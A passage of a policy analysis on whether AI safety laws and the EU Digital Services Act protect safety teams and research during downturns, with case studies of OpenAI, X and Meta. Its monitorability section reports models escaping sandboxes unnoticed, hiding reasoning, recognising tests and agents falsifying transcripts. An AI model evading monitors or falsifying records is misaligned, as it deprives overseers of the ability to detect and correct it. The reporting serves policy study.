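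The agreement sets no fines, but disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end it without the Attorney General's written consent. That makes it much harder to get out of than a safety framework, which OpenAI can rewrite at any time. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar terms in Delaware.

The rule about resources could be powerful in a downturn. If the committee wanted ten people to check the company's tests and the finance department refused, the nonprofit's board could insist. But the board would have to be willing to, and most of its directors are also directors of the company. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are not. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six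 weeks before the agreement's deadline for a second such director. As of that month, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. If closing a testing team is one, the directors couldn't lawfully approve it just to save money. If it is an ordinary staffing decision, the rule doesn't apply, and managers would probably never bring it to the board. According to the coalition, OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

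When the agreement was new, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since given some evidence, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or why the committee intervened.

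None of this prevented the changes of July 2026. The agreement requires OpenAI to warn the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it reorganizes the teams whose findings the committee relies on. Even full power to stop a release is of little use to the committee if nobody has run the tests that would show a reason to stop it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

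At the start of October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack independently.

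OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the details.

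The three dispute this, and each describes a different conversation. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and without specifics, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting work and later asked IT to remove it, but IT never did.

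In a four-page letter, they warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. METR declined to comment to NPR.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Neither side has suggested that OpenAI was trying to save money, and three dismissals are weak evidence about the size of its safety budget. The dismissals matter more for p, the added chance that a regulator finds out about a cut and punishes it. SB 53's whistleblower clause doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it probably wouldn't cover an employee who was too frank with METR. If OpenAI's staff now say less to outside evaluators, a quiet cut becomes harder to detect, even if the company had good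 reasons for all three dismissals.

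## Alignment research that no law requires

Today, a developer that closed a team like OpenAI's Superalignment team probably wouldn't break any AI safety law. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 deal mainly with models that a company is building or has released, whereas long-horizon alignment research is meant for models that may be years away.

The table shows how the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) treat nine kinds of safety work. "Required" means less in California, where the company's own framework need only address the subject. An "example" is a method that the Chapter lists as one possible way to meet a broader duty.

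| Kind of work | The Code | SB 53, section 22757.12(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Required (Measure 3.2) | Required (item 2) |
| Tests designed to stop a model from hiding its abilities | Required (Appendix 3.2) | Absent |
| Safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks | Required (Measure 5.1) | Safeguards required, with no standard of robustness (item 3) |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Example (Measures 3.5 and 5.1) | Absent |
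| Model organisms | Example (Measure 3.2) | Absent |
| Safety of interacting AI agents | Example (Measure 5.1) | Absent |
| Interpretability | Absent | Absent |
| Oversight of models stronger than their overseers | Absent | Absent |
| Alignment theory | Absent, though quantitative safety guarantees are an example (Measure 5.1) | Absent |

Model organisms are simple models that researchers build to misbehave, for instance by deceiving people, in order to study the problem and test remedies. Interpretability researchers look for ways to infer a model's beliefs or intentions from its internal computations. Alignment theorists try to define ideas such as "agency" precisely enough for engineers to design AI systems whose behavior they can predict.

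Existing rules touch on some of this research indirectly. The Code gives testers access to a model's internal computations, which would let them use interpretability tools if good ones exist. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight (item 10). A company could respond by studying how to monitor such models, but it could also just limit their access.

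### What companies studied before the laws

Companies have funded a good deal of this research without being legally required to. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgments) and 19 were about interpretability. The categories closest to what the Code now requires, robustness (10 papers) and safety evaluations (9), made up less than a quarter.

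The companies had their own reasons for these choices. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Impressive interpretability work helps a company hire good researchers and may eventually help it design better models. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor the methods that would benefit them soonest. Within human feedback, for example, they thought companies would put less effort into debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, because it was still mostly speculative.

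They also named three categories that had few or no papers and in which they didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and AI that is safe by design. These categories had three papers in total. The Code now mentions all three kinds of work, but only as examples.

A count of papers is a crude measure of effort. It leaves out unpublished work and gives a paper that took two people a month the same weight as one that took 20 people a year. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a newer and broader count, covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading companies and universities, up to March 2025. It found that companies were increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing before release. Both counts end before the Code and SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the mandates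 have changed what companies study. They suggest that research no law requires does well in a boom, when it also helps to sell products and attract staff.

### Why the missing methods matter

Developers oversee their AI agents largely by having another model read what an agent does and what it writes while reasoning. This works only as long as the agent's actions and written reasoning reveal what it is trying to do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the method promising but fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) and asked developers to invest in research on it. Their co-authors included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer.

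The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has since found signs that the method is getting weaker. In May 2026 it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study of how oversight might degrade, based on 25 expert interviews. On December 2 it published test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

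A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes two experiments. In one, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. In the other experiment, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

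The researchers also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so if it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

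AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and OpenAI's research supports this view. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning can increase the model's control over what it does write. Companies take both steps to make their models more capable, so they can't easily avoid these side effects.

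Interpretability might be an alternative, since it doesn't depend on what a model writes, but it isn't ready. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger Henry (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". He also describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research tried to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the internal computations of the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query the model.

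The attack only partly supports the case for more research. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. A company can reduce much of the risk by using methods that already exist. The AISI results suggest that these methods will become less adequate with each generation of models, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved".

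### The case that the Code protects research

A lawyer could make a reasonable case for keeping an alignment team from the Code's binding clauses. All signatories must assess the risk of losing control of their models, and Appendix 1.4 lists deception and misalignment among the possible causes. Their tests must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimize the risk that a model deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They may not proceed with a model until they have found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing.

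The Code's definition of the state of the art also helps the lawyer, because it refers to the forefront of research rather than to what companies currently do. METR, in the notes to its example framework, takes this to mean that developers must "meet and exceed" best practices. One recital encourages signatories to advance the state of the art, and another calls for interpreting every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. If no existing method can show that a model is safe enough, the company needs someone to invent a new one.

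Suppose the hypothetical company has built a model that recognizes almost every test as a test. The company can't tell whether the model is hiding dangerous abilities, so it delays the launch, which costs $5 million a month. If its alignment team developed a reliable test three months before anyone else, the company would save $15 million, more than enough to justify the team's budget.

However, research often fails. The team's cost ($10 million a year) exceeds its commercial value ($4 million) by $6 million, so managers who consider only money will keep it only if they put its chance of success above 40%. A team adapting a known method to a new model might have such odds. A theorist whose ideas have a 2% chance of helping with this launch would save an expected $300,000, and the main benefit of her work, if there is one, may come in the 2030s. The Code's standards could therefore protect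 research months away from use, but they add almost nothing to the case for research that is years away.

### Complying without doing research

Even the research that is close to use has weaker protection than this suggests, because the company has other ways to comply.

The Code's most encouraging passages impose no duties. The recitals only state aims, so a company that does nothing to advance the state of the art breaks no commitment. Measure 5.1's examples include "emerging safety mitigations", such as ways to make a model's written reasoning transparent, but a company may choose other safeguards if they are good enough. METR seems to read the Code this way too. Its example framework marks which passages come from the Code, which come from SB 53 and which come directly from neither, and it puts the Code's example methods in the last group.

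The Code does require companies to look ahead a little. A signatory must estimate when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. Its Model Report must also describe, in general terms, any new safeguards it intends to add to future versions and more advanced models. But the signatory doesn't have to plan any. A company that had closed its alignment team could report that it planned to keep its present safeguards and see what else became available.

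The company could also rely on other people's research, because the Code requires it to use state-of-the-art methods no matter who developed them. Suppose the hypothetical company's alignment team publishes its results, and the company and four rivals each get $4 million of value a year from them. The research is then worth $20 million a year to the five companies together, twice its $10 million cost. But the company would come out $6 million ahead by closing the team, and $10 million ahead if a rival kept doing and publishing the same research. The Code slightly strengthens this temptation by encouraging companies to share their testing methods, although sharing is sensible for other reasons.

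One of the five companies may pay for the research anyway in good years, but in a downturn all five might wait for someone else to do it. Best practice could then stop advancing, because the Code defines it by what such companies accept. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since it only requires a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework.

State-of-the-art methods would remain available, but they may stop working on newer models. Suppose the monitor in AISI's sandbox experiment was the best available throughout. A company that used it on an older model and then on Mythos 5.2 would have met the same standard both times, even though the share of attempted escapes the monitor missed rose from under 15% to 45%. At some point the company would have to conclude that the risk was no longer acceptable, but it would be applying criteria it had written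 itself.

Universities and governments could continue to advance the state of the art. Delaney and colleagues note that academics are well placed to study interpretability, which doesn't require the largest models. Outsiders would presumably find it harder to study the behavior of unreleased models, because they need the developer's cooperation. AISI has access to unreleased models, and in October 2026 it set out plans to develop better practices with the industry, which could later inform formal technical standards. But AISI isn't trying to mandate anything, as its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear.

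METR's example framework gives an idea of what a company's safety program might look like if it were written mainly to comply. The template is quite detailed about tests, calling for quick evaluations each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model is given new tools. Its eight parts cover risk assessment, safeguards, standards for evaluations, monitoring after release, reports, responsibilities, transparency and updates to the framework, but none is about research.

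METR isn't to blame for that, since it wrote the template to show what the two laws call for. It says it doesn't believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the contents if no regulation required them. A company's finance department might overlook that disclaimer and, if the template satisfied the company's lawyers, use it as a list of what to keep.

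### How required tests could push out research

Mandates could even harm long-horizon research, for a reason that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks and pays for results on those, the worker shifts time to them from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

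A safety researcher has the same problem if her employer can count the tests she runs but can't judge the quality of her research until years later. Imagine that she works 40 hours a week and enjoys both tasks, though each becomes less rewarding the longer she does it. The next hour of either task is worth $40 to her at first, and its value falls by $1 for every hour she has already spent on it that week. If T is her hours of testing, R her hours of research and b a bonus for each hour of testing, she divides her week so that the next hour of each is equally attractive:

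40 − T + b = 40 − R, with T + R = 40

| Bonus per hour of testing | Hours of testing | Hours of research |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 |

She works 40 hours in every case, so each extra hour of testing leaves one less hour for research. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both tasks may do best to pay a flat salary, even though one is easy to measure.

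A mandate affects a company's managers in a similar way, since it adds a penalty for neglecting the work that a regulator can check. Suppose a company spends $10 million on testing and $10 million on alignment research, and its leaders value the two equally. A downturn then forces them to cut the total to $10 million. Without a mandate, they would spend $5 million on each. If the law requires $6 million of testing, research gets $4 million, and if it requires the full $10 million, research gets nothing.

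Required tests would displace alignment research only if a company's budget were fixed or shrinking, because during a boom it could hire more testers without cutting research. Displacement also depends on leaders who would otherwise have funded the research, since a company that considered only money would have closed its alignment team with or without a mandate. There appears to be no public evidence of such displacement at an AI developer, but it would be unlikely to show up during the boom years.

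Holmström and Milgrom suggested solving this problem by giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A researcher who has no tests to run can't neglect her research for them. A company could also give research its own budget, set for several years. But an executive can more easily cut a separate research team, because closing it doesn't disturb any required work.

### Safety activity without safety benefit

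Crowding out would matter less if the required work were more useful than the work it displaces. Research on workplaces gives some reason to doubt that it is. In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Rae and Provan argue that much of what organizations do in the name of safety is only loosely connected to whether anyone gets hurt. Some activities change the work itself, such as putting a guard on a machine. Others show outsiders that the organization is safe, keep its procedures running or express its commitment to safety. An organization can do many of these other activities without making its work any less dangerous.

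A Model Report is partly meant to show outsiders that a model is safe. This evidence is valuable because a regulator can't supervise a company that produces none, but it becomes less useful when it stops reflecting how dangerous the model is. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good score shows less about how it will behave with customers, even though the test costs as much and takes up as many pages in the report.

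The Code addresses this problem by requiring that tests be valid outside the test environment and that the company minimize deception. An official could reject results from a model that had plainly recognized the test. But the official would need to know that a better test was possible, and in some cases no better test will be possible until somebody has done the research. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

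A downturn could be good for safety if it made companies drop useless routines and keep the useful ones. *Safety Clutter* (Rae, Provan and two colleagues, 2018) describes how useless routines accumulate. Legal duties make them hard to drop. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a required test that every model now recognizes, and $1 million on unrequired research into tests that models wouldn't recognize. Managers in a hurry would probably cut the research, because that carries no legal risk. To drop the test, the company would first have to persuade the AI Office that it had become worthless, or amend its framework and explain why.

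### What testing gives back to research

The best reply to the crowding-out argument is that testing and research often help each other. Holmström and Milgrom's result reverses if doing one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the first then encourages the second as well.

Legally required testing could support alignment research at an AI developer in several ways. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, which is close to exploratory research. The tests produce thousands of records of what models do under pressure, which researchers studying deception need. An alignment team can also share the testers' computing power, engineers and access to less restricted models, and some of the testers may want to do research themselves.

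These benefits could be large enough to save the hypothetical company's alignment team. Suppose the team can use $3 million worth of tools and computing power that the company has to provide for testing anyway, and its results save the testers $4 million a year. The team's cost falls from $10 million to $7 million and its value rises from $4 million to $8 million, so the company keeps it. These numbers are generous, but required testing can make other alignment research worth keeping in this way.

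Some evidence supports the reply. Delaney and colleagues wrote that rules requiring evaluations give companies a reason to do research and development on evaluations. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to justify training and releasing its models, so the company has a practical use for research on why monitorability is declining, even though no law requires that research. Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's authors, did the work before OpenAI dismissed him in October. His absence may slow this line of research more than the lack of a mandate does.

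However, a company's interest in evaluation research doesn't always match the public's. Delaney and colleagues warned that companies might want to develop the tests themselves so that they could shape them, possibly into tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. They suggested that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on it.

Research further from a product launch also benefits less from testing. Researchers who study hidden abilities, model organisms and monitoring can use the test team's data and tools every week, but a theorist who works on the concept of agency needs none of them. Delaney and colleagues judged that such foundational research is "not amenable to being mandated by regulation", because it is so speculative. If it produced a promising way to build safe AI, governments might then require companies to use that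 method, but somebody would have to fund the early work first.

The prospect of such a requirement may even discourage companies from doing the research. A developer that learned to explain its models' decisions might hasten rules requiring all developers, including itself, to provide explanations. Research on model organisms also carries a legal risk. If a company's own experiments show that a common training method can produce deceptive models, and one of its products later deceives people and causes serious harm, a court could more easily find that the company knew of the danger and was negligent. A company that never ran the experiments would be in a better legal position and would also have saved money in a downturn.

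## Trust and safety cuts at social media companies under the EU's Digital Services Act

The closest precedent for AI developers comes from social media. From late 2022, Twitter and Meta cut many of their trust and safety staff, the people who deal with harmful content and study what causes it. Online advertising had slowed, and Meta's annual revenue fell in 2022 for the first time. In the same months, the EU was introducing the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to manage the risks their services create.

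### What the Act requires of the largest platforms

The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They start four months after the European Commission designates a platform as very large, according to the legal text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The Commission made its first designations on April 25, 2023, so the rules took effect for those platforms in late August.

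A platform must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, including illegal content and harm to elections or children. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. One measure the Act lists is adapting "dedicated resources for content moderation", but a platform can choose others, so this clause doesn't oblige it to employ any particular number of moderators.

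Every year the platform must also pay an independent auditor to check whether it complies. If the auditor's opinion is not "positive", the platform has a month to adopt the recommended changes or explain why it won't.

The Act's staffing rule, Article 41, requires a platform to have a compliance function that is separate from its operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources" (adopted text published by the Council of the European Union). Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without that body's approval. The article also requires the management body to give risk management adequate resources but, like the EU's AI code, sets no amounts. It protects a senior post quite well, but the people in that post supervise moderation and risk assessment and mostly don't do the work.

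Article 42 goes further than the AI laws do by requiring public disclosure of staffing. Every six months, a platform must publish how many people moderate content for the EU, broken down by official language. It must also describe their qualifications, training and support, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. An AI developer, by contrast, describes its testers to the AI Office in a confidential report.

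Finally, platforms must give researchers who study systemic risks access to data that is already public on the platform. A national regulator can also order a platform to give approved academics access to internal data.

The Commission funds its supervision by charging the platforms a fee, capped at 0.05% of each platform's worldwide net income for the previous year. A platform that made a loss would therefore pay nothing. If several made losses in the same year, the Commission would presumably have to cover the shortfall from elsewhere or supervise less.

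### Twitter's cuts

Elon Musk finished buying Twitter, now called X, on October 27, 2022. The EU happened to publish the Digital Services Act in its Official Journal the same day, according to European Sources Online. About a week later, Musk laid off roughly half of the company's staff.

The best numbers on what this did to safety work come from Australia, whose online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to make X answer questions. eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives X's own figures for the change since the purchase:

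| Staff | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff worldwide | One third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators directly employed by X | More than half |
| Public policy staff worldwide | Almost 80% |

Most of X's moderators worked for contractors, and X reduced that group by only about 12%, but it lost four-fifths of its safety engineers. Contract moderators cost less and review one post at a time. Safety engineers build the systems that find harmful posts and slow their spread, which might have reduced the number of posts that moderators had to review. The total therefore doesn't show the large change in the kind of safety work that X could do.

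The EU's reports would not have shown this, because Article 42 covers the people who moderate content but not the engineers who support them. An AI law could have the same gap if it required developers to publish the number of people who run tests. A company could keep that number steady while dismissing the people who design better tests.

### Moderators after the duties began

X's first report under the DSA, in October 2023, listed 2,294 moderators. The Daily Dot found that fewer than 10% of them worked mainly in a language other than English. There were 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and two for Italian. The breakdown by language is useful because a large cut in one language may barely change the total. For example, losing one of the two Italian moderators would have halved the number working in Italian but reduced the total by only 0.04%.

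X's next report listed 1,849 moderators, 19% fewer than the previous one. X made this cut after the law's duties had started, so it is a better test of the law than the dismissals of 2022. In May 2024 the Commission formally asked X for internal documents about the cut. X had also reduced its coverage of EU languages from 11 to seven. EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation* shows that the Commission took its figures from X's own report.

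The duty to publish raised p, the chance that a cut is detected and punished in the budget inequality, at almost no cost to the Commission. But a regulator that notices a cut still has to show that the cut broke the law, and X had not fallen below any minimum in the DSA.

It was also unclear which staff the number included. According to Social Media Today, X wrote that its 1,849 moderators "are not specifically designated to only work on EU matters". They were apparently its whole moderation workforce, which would mean one moderator for about 297,000 users worldwide. A platform can comply by counting either its global staff or only the people assigned to Europe, so figures from platforms that count differently can't be compared.

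INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, compared reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from late 2024 and early 2025. It found very little moderation capacity in smaller languages, and readers of X's report couldn't match the hate speech users had reported with the posts X had removed. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six companies using their published moderator counts and found that the smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Nobody outside the companies could have done that study before the DSA. The gaps didn't violate Article 42, which only requires platforms to report them.

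### Research groups that no law required

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team studied the company's own algorithms and published unflattering results. In 2021, for example, it reported that the home timeline amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it examined. Musk dismissed almost the whole team in November 2022.

Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team two months earlier. The team's members, about two dozen people including engineers and ethicists, advised product teams on the harm that new features might do. Meta said the work would continue elsewhere in the company, much as OpenAI would later say about its own reorganized teams. That may have been partly true, but there is no public sign that Meta put the team back together, even though its revenue grew by 16% in 2023. An AI developer that closed its alignment team in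 a downturn might also not reopen it after revenue recovered.

The DSA would not have saved either team, because a platform can assess its risks, as the law requires, without employing anyone to discover new ones. The new duties did not displace this research either, since both teams were gone almost a year before the duties applied.

CrowdTangle is a harder case because the law did cover its purpose. Journalists and researchers used the tool, which Meta had owned since 2016, to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle that August. On April 30 the Commission opened a formal case against Meta, partly because the company planned to remove the tool without an adequate replacement, with European Parliament elections due in June. Meta responded by adding live displays of election posts for each EU country. It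 shut CrowdTangle down on August 14, after the elections but while the case was still open.

Meta offered a newer service, the Meta Content Library, but limited it mainly to academics and nonprofit researchers, so most newsrooms lost access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok weren't giving researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). The DSA thus gave researchers a legal claim to the data, a kind of protection Twitter's ethics team never had, but didn't entitle them to keep the tool they knew how to use or the support of the Meta employees who had maintained it.

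### Required work that left out the main risk

Even where the law required a task, a platform could do it narrowly. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three published annual reports on its systemic risks assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. One of the reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, and it produced at least 23,000 sexualized images of children. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok whether it is part of X's service or a related system.

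Internal documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The DSA's moderator counts didn't reveal this, and an auditor relying on X's description of its own service might not have asked about it. Letting AI developers write their own safety frameworks creates a similar problem, because a company that chooses what to assess can also decide which safety work gets staff.

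X's 2025 risk assessment describes the company's measures as "proportional to X's capacity" (X, 2025). The DSA passage that calls for proportionate measures ties them to the risks and does not mention a platform's capacity. If regulators accepted X's wording, a company could dismiss its safety staff and then cite its reduced capacity as a reason to do less. An AI developer in financial trouble might well try the same argument.

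The table compares what happened to different kinds of work.

| Work | Duty under the DSA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers | An independent function with a senior head | Platforms had to create it by August 2023 |
| Human moderators | Publish the numbers, with no minimum | X cut the total by 19% between two reports |
| Risk assessment | At least once a year | X published three reports but left out Grok |
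| Public data for outside researchers | Give access | X restricted access and promised to improve it after a fine |
| CrowdTangle | None to keep this particular tool | Meta closed it during the Commission's case |
| Twitter's ethics team | None | Musk dismissed almost all of it |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation team | None | Meta disbanded it |

The required tasks survived in some form, and the unrequired research groups disappeared. With so few cases, though, this pattern could have other causes.

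### How much the law explains

The DSA entered into force on November 16, 2022, but its duties for the largest platforms did not apply until August 2023. The deepest cuts at Twitter and Meta came before then, when the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaking those duties. So the cuts of 2022 don't show that platforms will ignore a mandate that is in force.

Twitter's cuts suggest that a mandate may not protect safety staff before it takes effect. The company's managers knew, or could easily have found out, that they would soon have to assess risks and publish staff numbers. They could have kept experienced people for that work but evidently preferred to save the salaries. A company that expects to need a team in nine months may still save money by dismissing it now and hiring a smaller one later. AI safety laws also tend to have long gaps between adoption and enforcement, and a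 downturn could arrive during one of them.

Musk's views and Twitter's finances are hard to separate as causes of the cuts. Twitter was losing advertisers, and the purchase had left it with large debts, so any owner would have looked for savings. But Musk also thought that the old management had moderated too much. In September 2023, about a month after the DSA duties began, X cut its election integrity team. Musk confirmed that the team was gone and accused it of having undermined election integrity. The DSA requires platforms to manage risks to elections, so its protection was presumably strongest for this team, but it didn't stop an owner who regarded the team as harmful from cutting it.

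Meta offers a partial comparison because it kept the same chief executive throughout. It too closed a research team and cut thousands of other jobs when its revenue fell, which suggests that cost pressure alone can cause much of the cutting. Politics seems to have mattered more in January 2025, when Meta was highly profitable and ended its fact-checking program in the United States shortly before President Trump returned to office. It kept the program running in the EU for the time being. The DSA may be one reason, since dropping fact-checkers in Europe would have invited questions about Meta's next risk assessment. This is probably the best sign in this history that the law protected some safety work, although outside fact-checkers did that work rather than Meta's own staff.

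### The case against X

The Commission opened its first formal case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on December 5, 2025. *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (PBS, 2025) describes the decision as the first of its kind under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the three breaches of transparency duties that led to the fine: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

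None of the three concerned the number of moderators. The original case also covered illegal content and X's resources for dealing with it, but the Commission left that part open and does not appear to have decided it by early December 2026.

The Commission's delay made cutting moderators less risky for X. Suppose that each of the 445 moderators missing from X's second report had cost €30,000 a year. X would save roughly €13 million a year, or €27 million in the two years that the Commission took to reach its decision. Even if the fine for this cut alone were €120 million, X would expect to lose money on the cut only if the chance of that fine was above 22%. With a one-year delay, the threshold would be 11%. A regulator that worked twice as fast could therefore deter the cut equally well with half the chance of a fine.

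The decision gave X 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In February 2026, X, its affiliates and Musk challenged the fine in court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* notes that this was the first court challenge to a fine under the Act, so the judges may decide how large later fines can be.

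In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X agreed to process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). If X meets that deadline, researchers will have adequate access in January 2027, almost three and a half years after the duty began. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, but the Commission approved it after clarifying several points.

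A second case, opened on January 26, 2026, concerns Grok and was still under way in December. Vergnolle considers it a test of whether the DSA works at all, because nobody disputes that sexual images of children are illegal. She also says the US government has pressed the EU to enforce the Act less. Similar pressure could also affect the AI rules.

### The cases against Meta

The case that the Commission opened on April 30, 2024 has produced several findings. The first part to finish was about how users report illegal content and challenge moderators' decisions. Meta agreed to make its reporting form available within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The change could matter to a lot of people. On November 30, 2026, 31 months after opening the case, the Commission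 made Meta's promises binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

| Subject | Case opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertisements and researchers' data | December 2023 | €120 million fine after two years, under appeal |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | Open |
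| Meta: reporting and complaints | April 2024 | Binding commitments after 31 months |
| Meta: researchers' data | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of October 2025 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of December 3, 2026 |

The finding on scams comes closest to addressing staffing. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission takes the preliminary view that Meta failed to protect users from millions of fraudulent advertisements, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged while Meta completed its first four required annual assessments. The possible remedies include "adequate training and resources to human reviewers". If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

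### Whether any jobs came back

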